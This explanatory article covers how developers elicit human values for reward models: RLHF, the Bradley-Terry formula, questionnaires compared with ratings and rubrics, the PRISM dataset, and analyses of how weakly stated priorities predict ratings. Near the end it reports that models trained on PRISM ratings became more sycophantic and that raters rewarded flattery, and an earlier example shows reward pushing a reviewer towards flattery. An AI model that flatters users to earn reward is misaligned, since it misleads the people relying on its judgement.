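# Eliciting human values for reward models: questionnaires compared with judgements made after seeing outputs

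## What does a reward model need from people, and how can they be asked?

A reward model is a program that scores each output of an AI system, and the score should track how well people would judge that output. Developers use reward models mainly to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on tasks that have no answer key. Tests can check whether computer code works, but there is no comparable check for whether a letter of condolence is good, so the scores have to come from people. Developers can ask people in general terms what they want from an AI system, or show them particular outputs and ask them to judge those. The answers can differ, and when they do, the choice of question affects what the AI system learns to do.

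### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself to receive higher numbers. In a video game, the reward can be the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviours for which nobody could easily write such a score, such as a simulated robot's backflip. They asked people to watch two clips of the system, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair. Because people couldn't watch everything the system tried, the researchers fitted a second model to the answers and trained the system on the reward it predicted. About an hour of feedback was enough to train the backflip, from judges who only needed to recognise a backflip and didn't have to know how to program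 one.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to text. Their task was to summarise posts from the website Reddit, and their procedure shows the steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) clearly:

1. Sample outputs. For each post the researchers gathered several summaries, some from the current language model, some from earlier versions, one from the person who wrote the post.
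2. Collect judgements. Paid labellers read the post and two summaries and picked the better summary.
3. Fit a reward model. The researchers trained a model to predict which summary the labellers would pick.
4. Train against it. The language model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards higher scores.

The researchers could then collect comparisons on the improved model's summaries and repeat the process. When training the language model, they subtracted β · log(π_new / π_start) from each score, where π_new and π_start are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the same summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model has learned only from the kind of text that labellers saw, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. The penalty keeps the language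 model from producing such text. The researchers judged the results by how often people preferred a model's summaries to the human-written ones. People did so 61% of the time for the trained model, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to instructions in general and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking saves labour because four responses yield six pairwise comparisons and nine yield 36.

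### From choices to scores

A choice between two outputs is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, all three projects relied on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B. If the scores are equal, the probability that people prefer A is one half, and it rises towards 1 as the gap r_A − r_B grows. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Solving the formula for the gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that people prefer A. If people prefer A in 60% of comparisons, the gap is ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41. If they prefer it in 75%, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 5.41 and 5 are equivalent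 to 0.41 and 0. This is why Ouyang and colleagues could shift all their scores so that responses written by people averaged zero.

Reward model training usually uses single choices rather than percentages. For each choice, the penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the output the person chose. The penalty is 0.69 if the model scores both outputs equally, 0.29 if it scores the chosen output 1.10 higher, and 1.39 if it scores the chosen output 1.10 lower. Over many comparisons, the average penalty is lowest when the gaps between scores match how often people choose each output.

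The formula is convenient, but it discards information about people's preferences. A 60% preference might mean that every judge leaned slightly towards A, or that six in ten were certain of A and the other four equally certain of B; both give a gap of 0.41. The formula also assumes that gaps add up, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C 90% of the time. If people's choices run in a circle, with C beating A, no set of scores fits them. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, lists such circles among the ways in which real preferences depart from the theory behind the method, along with preferences that drift during labelling or depend on how someone frames the question. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability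 of a choice could never exceed 95%, however large the gap.

Reward models built with the same general aim can also give different scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten openly available reward models, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed markedly, even between models from the same developer. A reward model is one estimate of what people prefer, and another developer's estimate may be quite different.

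### Four forms of judgement

Comparisons are only one way to ask. The forms differ in what the person has in front of them at the moment of answering.

People who fill in a questionnaire rate the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy or bluntness without seeing any outputs. Participants in the PRISM survey, described in the next section, answered questions of this kind. They had to remember or imagine the outputs that each quality might apply to, and two people who both rate bluntness as very important may be imagining quite different things.

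To give a rating, a person reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a number. Labellers for InstructGPT rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked whether it had particular faults, such as giving harmful advice. Developers can train a reward model to predict such numbers directly, without the Bradley-Terry formula, by minimising squared error.

In a comparison, a person sees two or more responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Christiano and colleagues preferred this form because, in some domains, people found it easier than giving a clip an absolute score. But *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a review of 95 papers, cites two from 2017 and 2018 in which numerical feedback was more useful than pairwise comparison.

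*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) tested ratings and comparisons on the same material. Annotators saw a prompt and two responses, rated each response from 1 to 5 on qualities including helpfulness, and then said which they preferred and how strongly. Preferences and differences in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90, so the two forms mostly agree. But when both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases, a difference that a five-point scale is too coarse to register. The best reward models from each form scored almost the same on a standard benchmark (93.0% for ratings, 92.7% for comparisons), and a combination reached 94.1%.

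The same project filtered its preference data heavily before it reached the reward model, leaving cases in which people largely agreed. Agreement among annotators on the raw preferences was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the tenth of tasks on which even those differed widely, which raised agreement to 0.843. They then removed another 22% of samples because the average preference was zero.

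A written criterion is a sentence about what a good output should do or avoid, and a rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights. People who write criteria work from quite different material. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by what the criteria are based on: the requirements of the task, a model's existing outputs, or outside knowledge such as legal and financial standards. Someone who drafts general principles for an AI system is in much the same position as someone filling in a questionnaire, whereas someone who writes down why one response beats another has just read both. Their criteria may look alike, and the finished rubric may not show whether its author was looking at outputs.

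To turn a rubric into a reward, a developer gives a language model the prompt, the response and the criteria, and has it check whether the response meets each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, add up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and divide by the sum of all the weights. In one version, they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose a rubric for reviewing a grant application has one of each, in that order: name the most serious flaw, point to the passage at fault, suggest a repair, and avoid undeserved praise. The weights add up to 2.9. A review that does everything except suggest a repair scores 2.6 / 2.9, or 0.90, while one that suggests a repair but fails the other three criteria scores 0.10. This method doesn't need a reward model trained on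 human choices, because people contribute earlier, by choosing the criteria and their weights.

### Practice in 2026

The format used in the 2017 to 2022 work on comparisons is still in use. Lambert, whose undated lecture refers to events of 2026, reports that almost everyone who trains on human preferences still uses pairwise comparisons, reduces them to a chosen and a rejected response, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Comparisons are also sold as a way to evaluate models. Arena, which runs a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests to firms.

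Rubrics are now used too, and their use has grown rapidly since 2022, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026). Some methods apply a fixed set of principles to every prompt, others use rubrics written for a single prompt, and others change the rubrics as the language model improves. Such training can work at a small scale. *Autorubric* (2026) trained on 80% of a set of 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had curated, and spent about $12 on the AI judge. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell during the last two.

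General criteria have done poorly in this role. Gunjal and colleagues tried one fixed list for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", and it did worse than rubrics specific to each prompt. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tests general criteria more directly, on long research reports. General rubrics written by people predicted which of two reports a human judge would prefer at a rate close to chance. Rubrics from a model trained on human preferences between reports did better, but even the best were right only about 65% of the time. People may sincerely want accuracy and good organisation, but those criteria cannot separate two reports that both meet them, so these results don't prove that people misdescribe what they want.

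That project also shows that researchers no longer have to choose between comparisons and rubrics, because it used comparisons to train a rubric generator. With either method, the quality of the elicitation matters more once training begins. *RubricCraft* (2026) points out that when a rubric becomes the reward, training pushes the language model toward the rubric's defects.

### What should the scores stand for?

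What people prefer can depend on when they are asked. Suppose a user preparing a grant application wants an AI system to review the draft. In a questionnaire, the user rates blunt criticism as very important and encouragement as hardly important. The system then produces two reviews. One is full of praise and mentions a few typing errors. The other points out that the budget does not add up and the central claim has no evidence behind it. The user gives the flattering review five out of five and the blunt one three. Four months later the funder rejects the application because of the budget, and the user wishes somebody had told them.

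The questionnaire answer is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want. The ratings imply the opposite preference, called a revealed preference. The regret belongs to a third category, endorsement after experience, which is the judgement a person makes after using an output and seeing the results. In this case, the user does not endorse the choice of the flattering review.

Each of these could train a reward model. If three in four users pick the flattering review when they read it, the Bradley-Terry formula scores that review 1.10 higher than the blunt one, and training pushes the AI system towards flattery. The formula doesn't account for when users were asked, so if the developer asked again after the funders had replied and three in four now picked the blunt review, the blunt review would score 1.10 higher.

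The last judgement in the example is not necessarily the true one. The blunt review might have been mistaken about the budget, or so harsh that the user gave up on a decent proposal. Nor is the high rating for the flattering review simply an error to correct, since a person who asks for bluntness may imagine a frank colleague rather than a cold list of faults, and may discover the difference only on reading the list. The user may also have had no settled view before seeing the two reviews and formed one on the spot, which psychologists call a constructed preference.

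Economists argued over the gap between choice and preference long before language models existed. Lambert cites Amartya Sen, who in 1973 denied that a person's choices are the same as their preferences, and Albert Hirschman, who pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. The user in the example can enjoy praise and still wish they preferred to hear the truth. Machine learning papers do not use this vocabulary consistently. For example, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT reflects the "stated preferences" of a particular group, but they mostly meant labellers' choices between outputs.

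Those labellers were not the users either. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller who only reads a prompt may misjudge what its author intended. Labellers' choices also depend on their instructions. In an earlier project on summaries, labellers had favoured outputs that the researchers thought fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely until they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. After such training, labellers' choices reflect the researchers' standard of quality at least as much as the labellers' own taste.

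Showing people outputs therefore solves only part of the problem. They can review the application instead of imagining that they do, but they still cannot find out how it fares. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they first asked labellers to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output, and instead asked about things a labeller could see on the page, such as sexual or violent content. Labellers could answer these questions, but their answers did not measure later harm.

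Summaries raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. Their labellers could see the post, so they had to imagine that reader, and they did not have to act on what the summary left out. To learn what such a reader would think afterwards, a developer would have to record who received which output, wait, and ask again. Any of the four forms of judgement would work for that second question, but the procedures described here collect judgements while people read or watch.

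## How are questionnaire answers turned into a reward?

Questionnaire answers describe qualities, such as factuality or creativity, but a reward model has to score particular pieces of text. To get from answers to scores, developers can use the answers as weights in a formula, give them to a model as a description of the user, or turn them into written principles. In each case, the reward depends heavily on what the questionnaire asked and how people used its scales.

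### The PRISM survey

PRISM is a public dataset that pairs people's questionnaire answers with their ratings of model outputs. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. All of them completed the survey, and 1,396 then talked with language models and rated the responses.

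Eight survey items covered the behaviour of AI systems. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that each item began "It is important that an AI language model..." and then named an attribute: factuality, fluency, helpfulness, safety, creativity, diversity, alignment with the participant's values, or personalisation. Participants moved a slider between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". The software recorded the position as a number from 0 to 100 but did not show it, because the researchers didn't want one answer to anchor the next.

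Participants also wrote two short texts. One, which Kirk and colleagues call a "constitution", described how an AI system should always behave, what the participant did not want to see, and how the system should adapt to different tasks. The other described the participant's own values and guiding principles. Participants could also add anything else that mattered to them in a separate box, and 332 people, more than a fifth of the sample, did so. This suggests that a fixed list of eight attributes leaves things out.

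Most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important. Average scores were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16, so these answers do little to distinguish participants. Opinions on value alignment varied much more, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. But a high score on that item shows only that a person wants an AI system to share their values, so a developer would still have to find out what those values are.

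### General value questionnaires

Psychologists and political scientists built questionnaires to measure people's values long before chatbots existed. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, including security, stimulation and universalism. He arranges them in a circle with similar values next to each other, and sorts them into four groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. His Portrait Values Questionnaire consists of short descriptions of people, such as someone who avoids anything that might endanger their safety. Respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person resembles them.

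To score the questionnaire, a researcher averages the respondent's answers for each value and then subtracts their average over all the items. Someone who averages 4.0 overall and 5.2 on security scores +1.2 for security. The ten scores form a value profile, which van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) define in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* as the relative importance a person gives to each value.

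The World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries, asks more direct questions about matters such as religion, abortion, trust and the upbringing of children. Researchers often reduce the answers to a position on two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with ten items. They recoded the answers to run in the same direction, standardised the scores across about 94,000 respondents and split each dimension at zero, which gave four groups. The largest, with traditional and survival values, held 41.0% of respondents, and the smallest, with traditional and self-expression values, held 12.8%.

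The two instruments make different comparisons. A Schwartz profile shows that security matters more to someone than stimulation does, while a position on the World Values Survey map shows that they are more secular than most other respondents. Neither instrument covers AI systems. Someone who values security may or may not want a cautious chatbot, so a developer who uses the profile has to assume that the two are connected.

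Such connections may not be strong. Van der Meer and colleagues compared the value profiles of Reddit users who had agreed or disagreed with each other, in 100 tests across five communities. Most tests favoured the hypothesis that users who disagreed had profiles as similar as those of users who agreed. The researchers estimated the profiles from users' comments, though, so estimation errors could have hidden a real link.

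### Answers as weights

The simplest way to get a reward from a questionnaire is the weighted average that Gunjal and colleagues used for rubrics, except that an output gets a graded score on each attribute instead of a pass or fail:

R(output) = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ)

Here s₁ is the output's score on the first attribute, say creativity, and w₁ is the importance the person gave to creativity. The questionnaire supplies only the weights. The attribute scores have to come from human raters or from a model trained to imitate them. Someone therefore still has to look at outputs, but it doesn't have to be the person who answered the questionnaire.

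Suppose Ana rates creativity 90, safety 95 and factuality 100, while Ben rates them 20, 50 and 80. An AI system gives two responses to the same prompt: an imaginative one that scores 1.0 on creativity, 0.6 on safety and 0.5 on factuality, and a careful one that scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. If we average these scores using Ana's ratings as weights, the imaginative response scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.64. Using Ben's ratings instead, the careful response scores higher, by 0.73 to 0.60.

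Ana and Ben may not really disagree. Some people push every slider towards the right-hand end, as Ana may be doing, while others use the full width. A common correction is to standardise each person's ratings by subtracting that person's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Ana's mean is 95 and her standard deviation is 5, while Ben's are 50 and 30. After the correction, both score −1 for creativity, 0 for safety and +1 for factuality.

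The correction removes an error if Ana and Ben hold the same views and differ only in how they use a slider. But if Ana wants all three qualities almost equally and Ben cares little about creativity, the correction erases a real difference. Three numbers from each person are not enough to tell which is true.

The standardised numbers also make poor weights. They add up to zero, so a weighted average would require dividing by zero, and a plain weighted sum gives the careful response +0.5 and the imaginative one −0.5 for both people. Training would therefore push the AI system away from creativity, even though Ana rated it 90 out of 100. Standardisation also magnifies small slips in moving a slider. If Ana moves the creativity slider five points to the right, her profile changes from (−1, 0, 1) to (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), while the same movement barely changes Ben's, to (−0.97, −0.06, 1.03). If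 a person puts every slider at 100, the standard deviation is zero and the profile can't be calculated.

Schwartz's method subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Ana's scores would then be (−5, 0, 5) and Ben's (−30, 0, 30). This keeps Ben's wider spread, which could mean that he made sharper distinctions or only that he uses more of the slider. Kirk and colleagues, who also used such sliders for rating responses, concede that slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. Rankings would not help here, because Ana and Ben rank the three attributes in the same order.

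Whether Ana and Ben have similar values depends on the measure. Van der Meer and colleagues used several, including Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of the values, and Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between two profiles after converting each to shares of its total. Ana and Ben have a Kendall's τ of 1, which is a perfect match. Their Manhattan distance is 0.36, on a scale from 0 (identical profiles) to 2 (nothing in common). A developer who groups users by their values would put Ana and Ben together using Kendall's τ but might separate them using Manhattan distance.

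### Answers as a profile

A developer can skip the formula and give the answers, in words, to a reward model or to a language model acting as judge. Ghate and colleagues built EVALUESTEER to test how well this works. They took 18 World Values Survey respondents, chosen for variety, and rewrote each person's answers as about 200 statements, such as "God is not important in my life". They combined each person's statements with each of 16 sets of style preferences, such as for short or long responses and a warm or cold tone, which gave 288 artificial users.

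For their test questions, Ghate and colleagues used 24 prompts that PRISM participants had typed. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each prompt, leaning opposite ways on a survey item, and then rewrote them in different styles. Four language models and two reward models trained on human preferences then had to pick the reply that suited the user.

The accuracy of the best of the six models rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with the full one. With only the relevant statements, it exceeded 99%, but the researchers had kept only items that a strong model, GPT-4.1, always answered correctly when given just those statements. The near-perfect figure therefore confirms that the items are solvable, and the drop to 75% shows how much trouble the models had finding the few statements that applied.

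In one published profile, the respondent would not like immigrants as neighbours and agrees that immigration increases crime. They also agree that immigration fills important job vacancies, and think the government should let foreigners come to work as long as there are jobs. A judge choosing between a welcoming and a hostile reply about border policy can use this profile to support either choice.

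All six models also favoured replies in the user's preferred style over replies that matched the user's values, by about 33 percentage points on average, when they were not told which mattered more. The imbalance persisted when the researchers supplied equal numbers of value and style statements. Without a profile, the models tended to favour secular replies. A judge that overlooks part of a profile and reverts to this default will therefore serve religious users worse than secular ones.

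These six models date from 2025 or earlier and several are small, so current ones may find the relevant statements more reliably. The design would still be limited, because none of the survey respondents read the replies. Ghate and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it matched the values in the profile, and they acknowledge that people's preferences are sometimes inconsistent with their stated values. A perfect score would show that a model can apply a profile, but the person behind the profile might still have chosen the other reply.

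### Answers as principles

Questionnaires can also produce rules for everyone. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Anthropic kept statements that had support across different groups of voters, merged overlapping ones, and reworded the results as principles for a chatbot.

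Anthropic already had a method for training a model on a list of principles. A language model chooses which of two responses better fits a principle, and its choices train a reward model in the same way that human choices would. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the list it had written itself. The two lists overlapped by roughly half. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

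Votes avoid the problem with Ana's and Ben's sliders because every vote counts the same, but this also means that weak agreement counts as much as deep conviction. The voters also don't make every judgement. Anthropic's staff decided how to merge and reword the statements, and a language model determined what each principle implied for a particular pair of responses.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

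Everyone who fills in a fixed questionnaire answers the same questions, including ones about things they don't care about. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 choose each question based on the answers so far. They gave 388 people up to five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Each participant then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what that person had said earlier.

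| Method | What people did | Participants | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | Wrote a paragraph about their preferences | 86 | All three |
| Random examples | Judged articles drawn at random | 30 | Articles |
| Varied examples | Judged articles drawn from different topics | 31 | Articles |
| Generated cases | Judged cases that GPT-4 invented | 80 | All three |
| Yes-or-no questions | Answered general questions from GPT-4 | 80 | All three |
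| Open questions | Answered general questions in their own words | 81 | All three |

The main measures were the probability that GPT-4 gave to the answer the person chose and how quickly that probability rose during the five minutes. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on all three subjects, although the sample was too small to establish the difference for stealing bread. For articles, open questions clearly beat both kinds of ready-made example. For email addresses, generated cases were the only GPT-4 method that did significantly better than asking nothing. People mostly found the interactive methods less demanding than writing a paragraph, and answering GPT-4 did not visibly shift their later judgements.

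Written descriptions of email rules made the predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. That could be chance, but Li and colleagues also noticed that some people's rules didn't match their judgements. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant had answered sincerely but hadn't thought of universities. Showing the participant a generated address ending in ".edu" could have revealed the mistake, but the method would then no longer be purely a questionnaire, because the participant would be judging a concrete example.

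Researchers have since studied the harder problem of finding out what kind of response a user wants. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests whether a model can uncover a simulated user's hidden preferences over several turns of conversation, in tasks that range from Twenty Questions to summarising a document. *PrefDisco* (2025) runs a similar test on medical, mathematical and everyday reasoning. In 29% of the attempts to ask about preferences on that benchmark, the final response suited the user less well than a generic one would have. This can happen when a model asks about the wrong things and then gives the answers too much weight.

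*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small statistical model to choose questions. The model first learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For each new user, it then picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the user's other preferences.

One version works as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose half of all users are casual readers and half are formal ones, and that 90% of casual readers but only 20% of formal ones want a conversational tone. A new user says yes to a conversational tone. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are a casual reader rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.82. If 80% of casual readers and 10% of formal ones like humour, the estimated probability that this user likes humour rises from 45% to 67%, even though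 the system never asked about it. A question about factuality would have barely changed these estimates, because nearly everyone says yes to it.

Bose and colleagues report results on a scale where 0 is a response written with no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100 is one written with full knowledge of them. After five questions, their method scored between 77 and 87 on four sets of problems. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions scored between 55 and 76, and one that was only instructed to ask good questions scored between 18 and 31. But a system that asked nothing and assumed every user had the average preferences for the task scored between 72 and 82, only four to six points below their method.

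All the users were simulated with fixed preferences, so they always had an answer. Bose and colleagues note that real users are noisier and less consistent, and that the method does not help people form preferences they haven't yet considered. A real user who has never thought about humour in medical advice, for example, may make up an answer.

### Advantages of asking first

Questionnaires are cheap. PRISM participants earned about £10.50 on average for the survey and the conversations together. Eight slider positions can also apply to any number of future outputs, while a rating applies only to the one the person read.

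Principles can also cover outputs that nobody has produced yet. A reward model trained on comparisons is unreliable for text unlike anything its labellers saw, whereas a principle against flattery applies even to forms of flattery that no model has produced. But a principle can give the wrong result in new cases, as the email rule did in cases its author had never imagined.

People can read questionnaire answers and dispute them. A user who finds "prefers short answers" in a profile can remove it, and Ghate and colleagues think systems that keep such profiles should let users inspect and delete them. Voters can object to a principle before anyone trains a model on it. It would be hard to dispute thousands of choices between pairs of responses in the same way, because people can't tell from a single choice which rule it supports.

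Questionnaire answers depend less than ratings do on what current models write. Kirk and colleagues instructed the 21 models in PRISM to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer, so a participant who would have liked a thorough answer of 500 words could say so in the survey but couldn't show it through ratings. Survey answers still depend partly on existing models, because 84% of the participants had already used language models in some form. What they said they wanted from AI partly reflected what they had liked and disliked in the models of 2023.

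## Do questionnaire answers predict which outputs people reward?

Questionnaire answers predict people's ratings only weakly, and the apparent strength of the link depends on how researchers measure the qualities named in the questions. Researchers can check this with PRISM because its participants set the importance sliders before rating actual responses. After each conversation, participants also said how well their favourite first response had done on the surveyed attributes and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. Kirk and colleagues, who built the dataset, found that these later answers correlated only weakly with the sliders.

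A weak link between questionnaire answers and ratings can mean that people don't know what drives their ratings, in which case asking them in advance won't help much. It can also mean that they do know, but the researchers' measure of "factual" misses what they meant by the word. A better measure could then make the same answers useful. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper from October 2026, Chen, Zheng and Zhu try to work out which explanation is true of PRISM.

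### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The analysis covers 29,347 responses that 1,396 participants rated at the start of 7,978 conversations. Up to four models responded to each opening prompt, and the participant rated each response from 1 to 100. The median gap between the highest and lowest ratings in a conversation was 52 points.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu computed twelve features from the text of each response. Seven were stand-ins, or text proxies, for attributes that had a slider. For factuality they counted numbers and capitalised words, for safety they counted cautionary phrases, and for helpfulness they measured how close the response was in meaning to the prompt. The other five features had no slider: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI". They then fitted this formula:

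rating = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ... + β₁₂x₁₂ + μ + π + ε

Each x measures how far a response differs on one feature from the other responses in the same conversation, in standard deviations. Each β is the weight on that feature, the number of rating points associated with one extra standard deviation. The term α is a separate baseline for each conversation. It accounts for whatever the responses have in common, such as a hard prompt or a generous rater, so the weights reflect only differences between one person's ratings of responses to the same prompt. The terms μ and π similarly account for which model wrote the response and where the response appeared on the screen, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

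If the sliders predict ratings, people with different priorities should have different weights. To test this, the researchers replaced each weight β with β + γS, where S is the person's stated importance for the matching attribute. Suppose β is 4 for relevance to the prompt and γ is 1. Someone whose helpfulness slider is one standard deviation above their own average gives 5 extra points for each standard deviation increase in relevance, while someone whose slider is one below gives 3. If γ is zero, both give 4, and the slider doesn't predict how much weight they give to relevance.

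S is standardised within each person, as in the earlier example, so Ana and Ben would get identical predictions. This part leaves out 33 participants because they gave all seven attributes the same rating.

The researchers wrote a time-stamped plan before fitting these models but did not register it publicly. They later added several of the analyses described below, which they label exploratory.

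### Length and other influences outside the questionnaire

Length had the largest weight of all twelve features, at 5.56 rating points per standard deviation. Relevance to the prompt had a weight of 3.69, lists and headings 1.93, and coherence 1.58. Refusals and disclaimers lowered a response's rating by 2.14 points. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05), although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

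Which model wrote a response and where it appeared on screen together explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven text proxies raised this to 22.6%, adding the five features without a slider instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding both sets raised it to 25.6%. In later turns, when participants compared two responses from the same model, they still gave 1.84 more points for each additional standard deviation of length.

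*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It brought back 530 of the original participants in September 2025, almost two years after they had filled in the survey. The participants typed a prompt, saw responses from four anonymous models side by side, and picked the one they liked best. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of a response being the favourite by 1.57. A person choosing between two otherwise equally appealing responses would therefore pick the one that is 100 characters longer about 61% of the time.

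Participants may not have thought of this as a preference for length. In the 2023 data, they perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, and responses with lists and headings as more helpful and creative. These associations were small, but for most attributes, one of the features without a slider predicted people's perceptions better than the proxy the researchers had designed for that attribute.

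Chen, Zheng and Zhu connect this with a 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements and explain them with plausible theories about what should have mattered. These explanations can be accurate, but they go wrong when the real influence is not obvious. A participant who says they chose a response because it was informative may be describing a real impression without noticing that the response's length helped to create it.

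The reasons PRISM participants gave fit this account. These reasons were closely related to how well participants thought the response had done on the attribute in question (standardised association of 0.55) and barely related to the response's measured features (0.03 for length). But participants gave their reasons and perceptions together, after the conversation, so part of the association with perceptions may come from similar wording or from people justifying a choice they had already made.

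People may have had good reason to prefer longer responses. The 50-word instruction kept PRISM responses short, and about 13% stopped mid-sentence because they hit a limit, so an extra sentence may well have contained something people needed. The weight on length was also 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose with the length of the prompt. The weight could be much smaller, or even negative, among responses of several hundred words.

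In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had a language model score every conversation for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. They define sycophancy as excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement. Models trained on the 2023 ratings scored half a point higher than models without that training. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, even after the researchers allowed for length. The PRISM sliders did not cover flattery, so participants could not use them to object to it.

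### Stated priorities and perceived qualities

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested whether the sliders changed the weights on the matching text proxies and found little evidence that they did. The average γ across the seven attributes was 0.09 (standard error 0.08), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the most promising single result, people who put helpfulness relatively high gave more weight to relevance (γ = 0.69), but this was not statistically significant after correction for testing seven attributes.

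This is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge, because most of the proxies were poor measures of what participants perceived. The density of numbers and capitalised words had an association of only 0.01 with perceived factuality, and cautionary phrases had one of −0.01 with perceived safety. A response can be full of names and dates and still be wrong, so someone who cares about factuality has no reason to reward names and dates in themselves.

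The researchers therefore measured the same attributes in two other ways. The first, which they call a lens composite, combined all twelve features, weighting each by how well it predicted participants' perceptions of the attribute. The name comes from the lens model in psychology, in which a judge uses observable cues to infer qualities that can't be observed directly. The second measure used each AI model's reputation instead of the text of its responses. A model got a high factuality score if other participants had found its responses factual, and the researchers tested whether people who prioritised factuality gave that model's responses relatively higher ratings. They built both measures from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

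| Measure of the attribute | Average γ when tested separately | Average γ when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The sliders are thus linked to ratings when the measure comes from other people's perceptions. The difference between the top and bottom rows held in all 50 random splits of the participants. The lens composites fall in between, but their difference from either neighbouring row could be due to chance.

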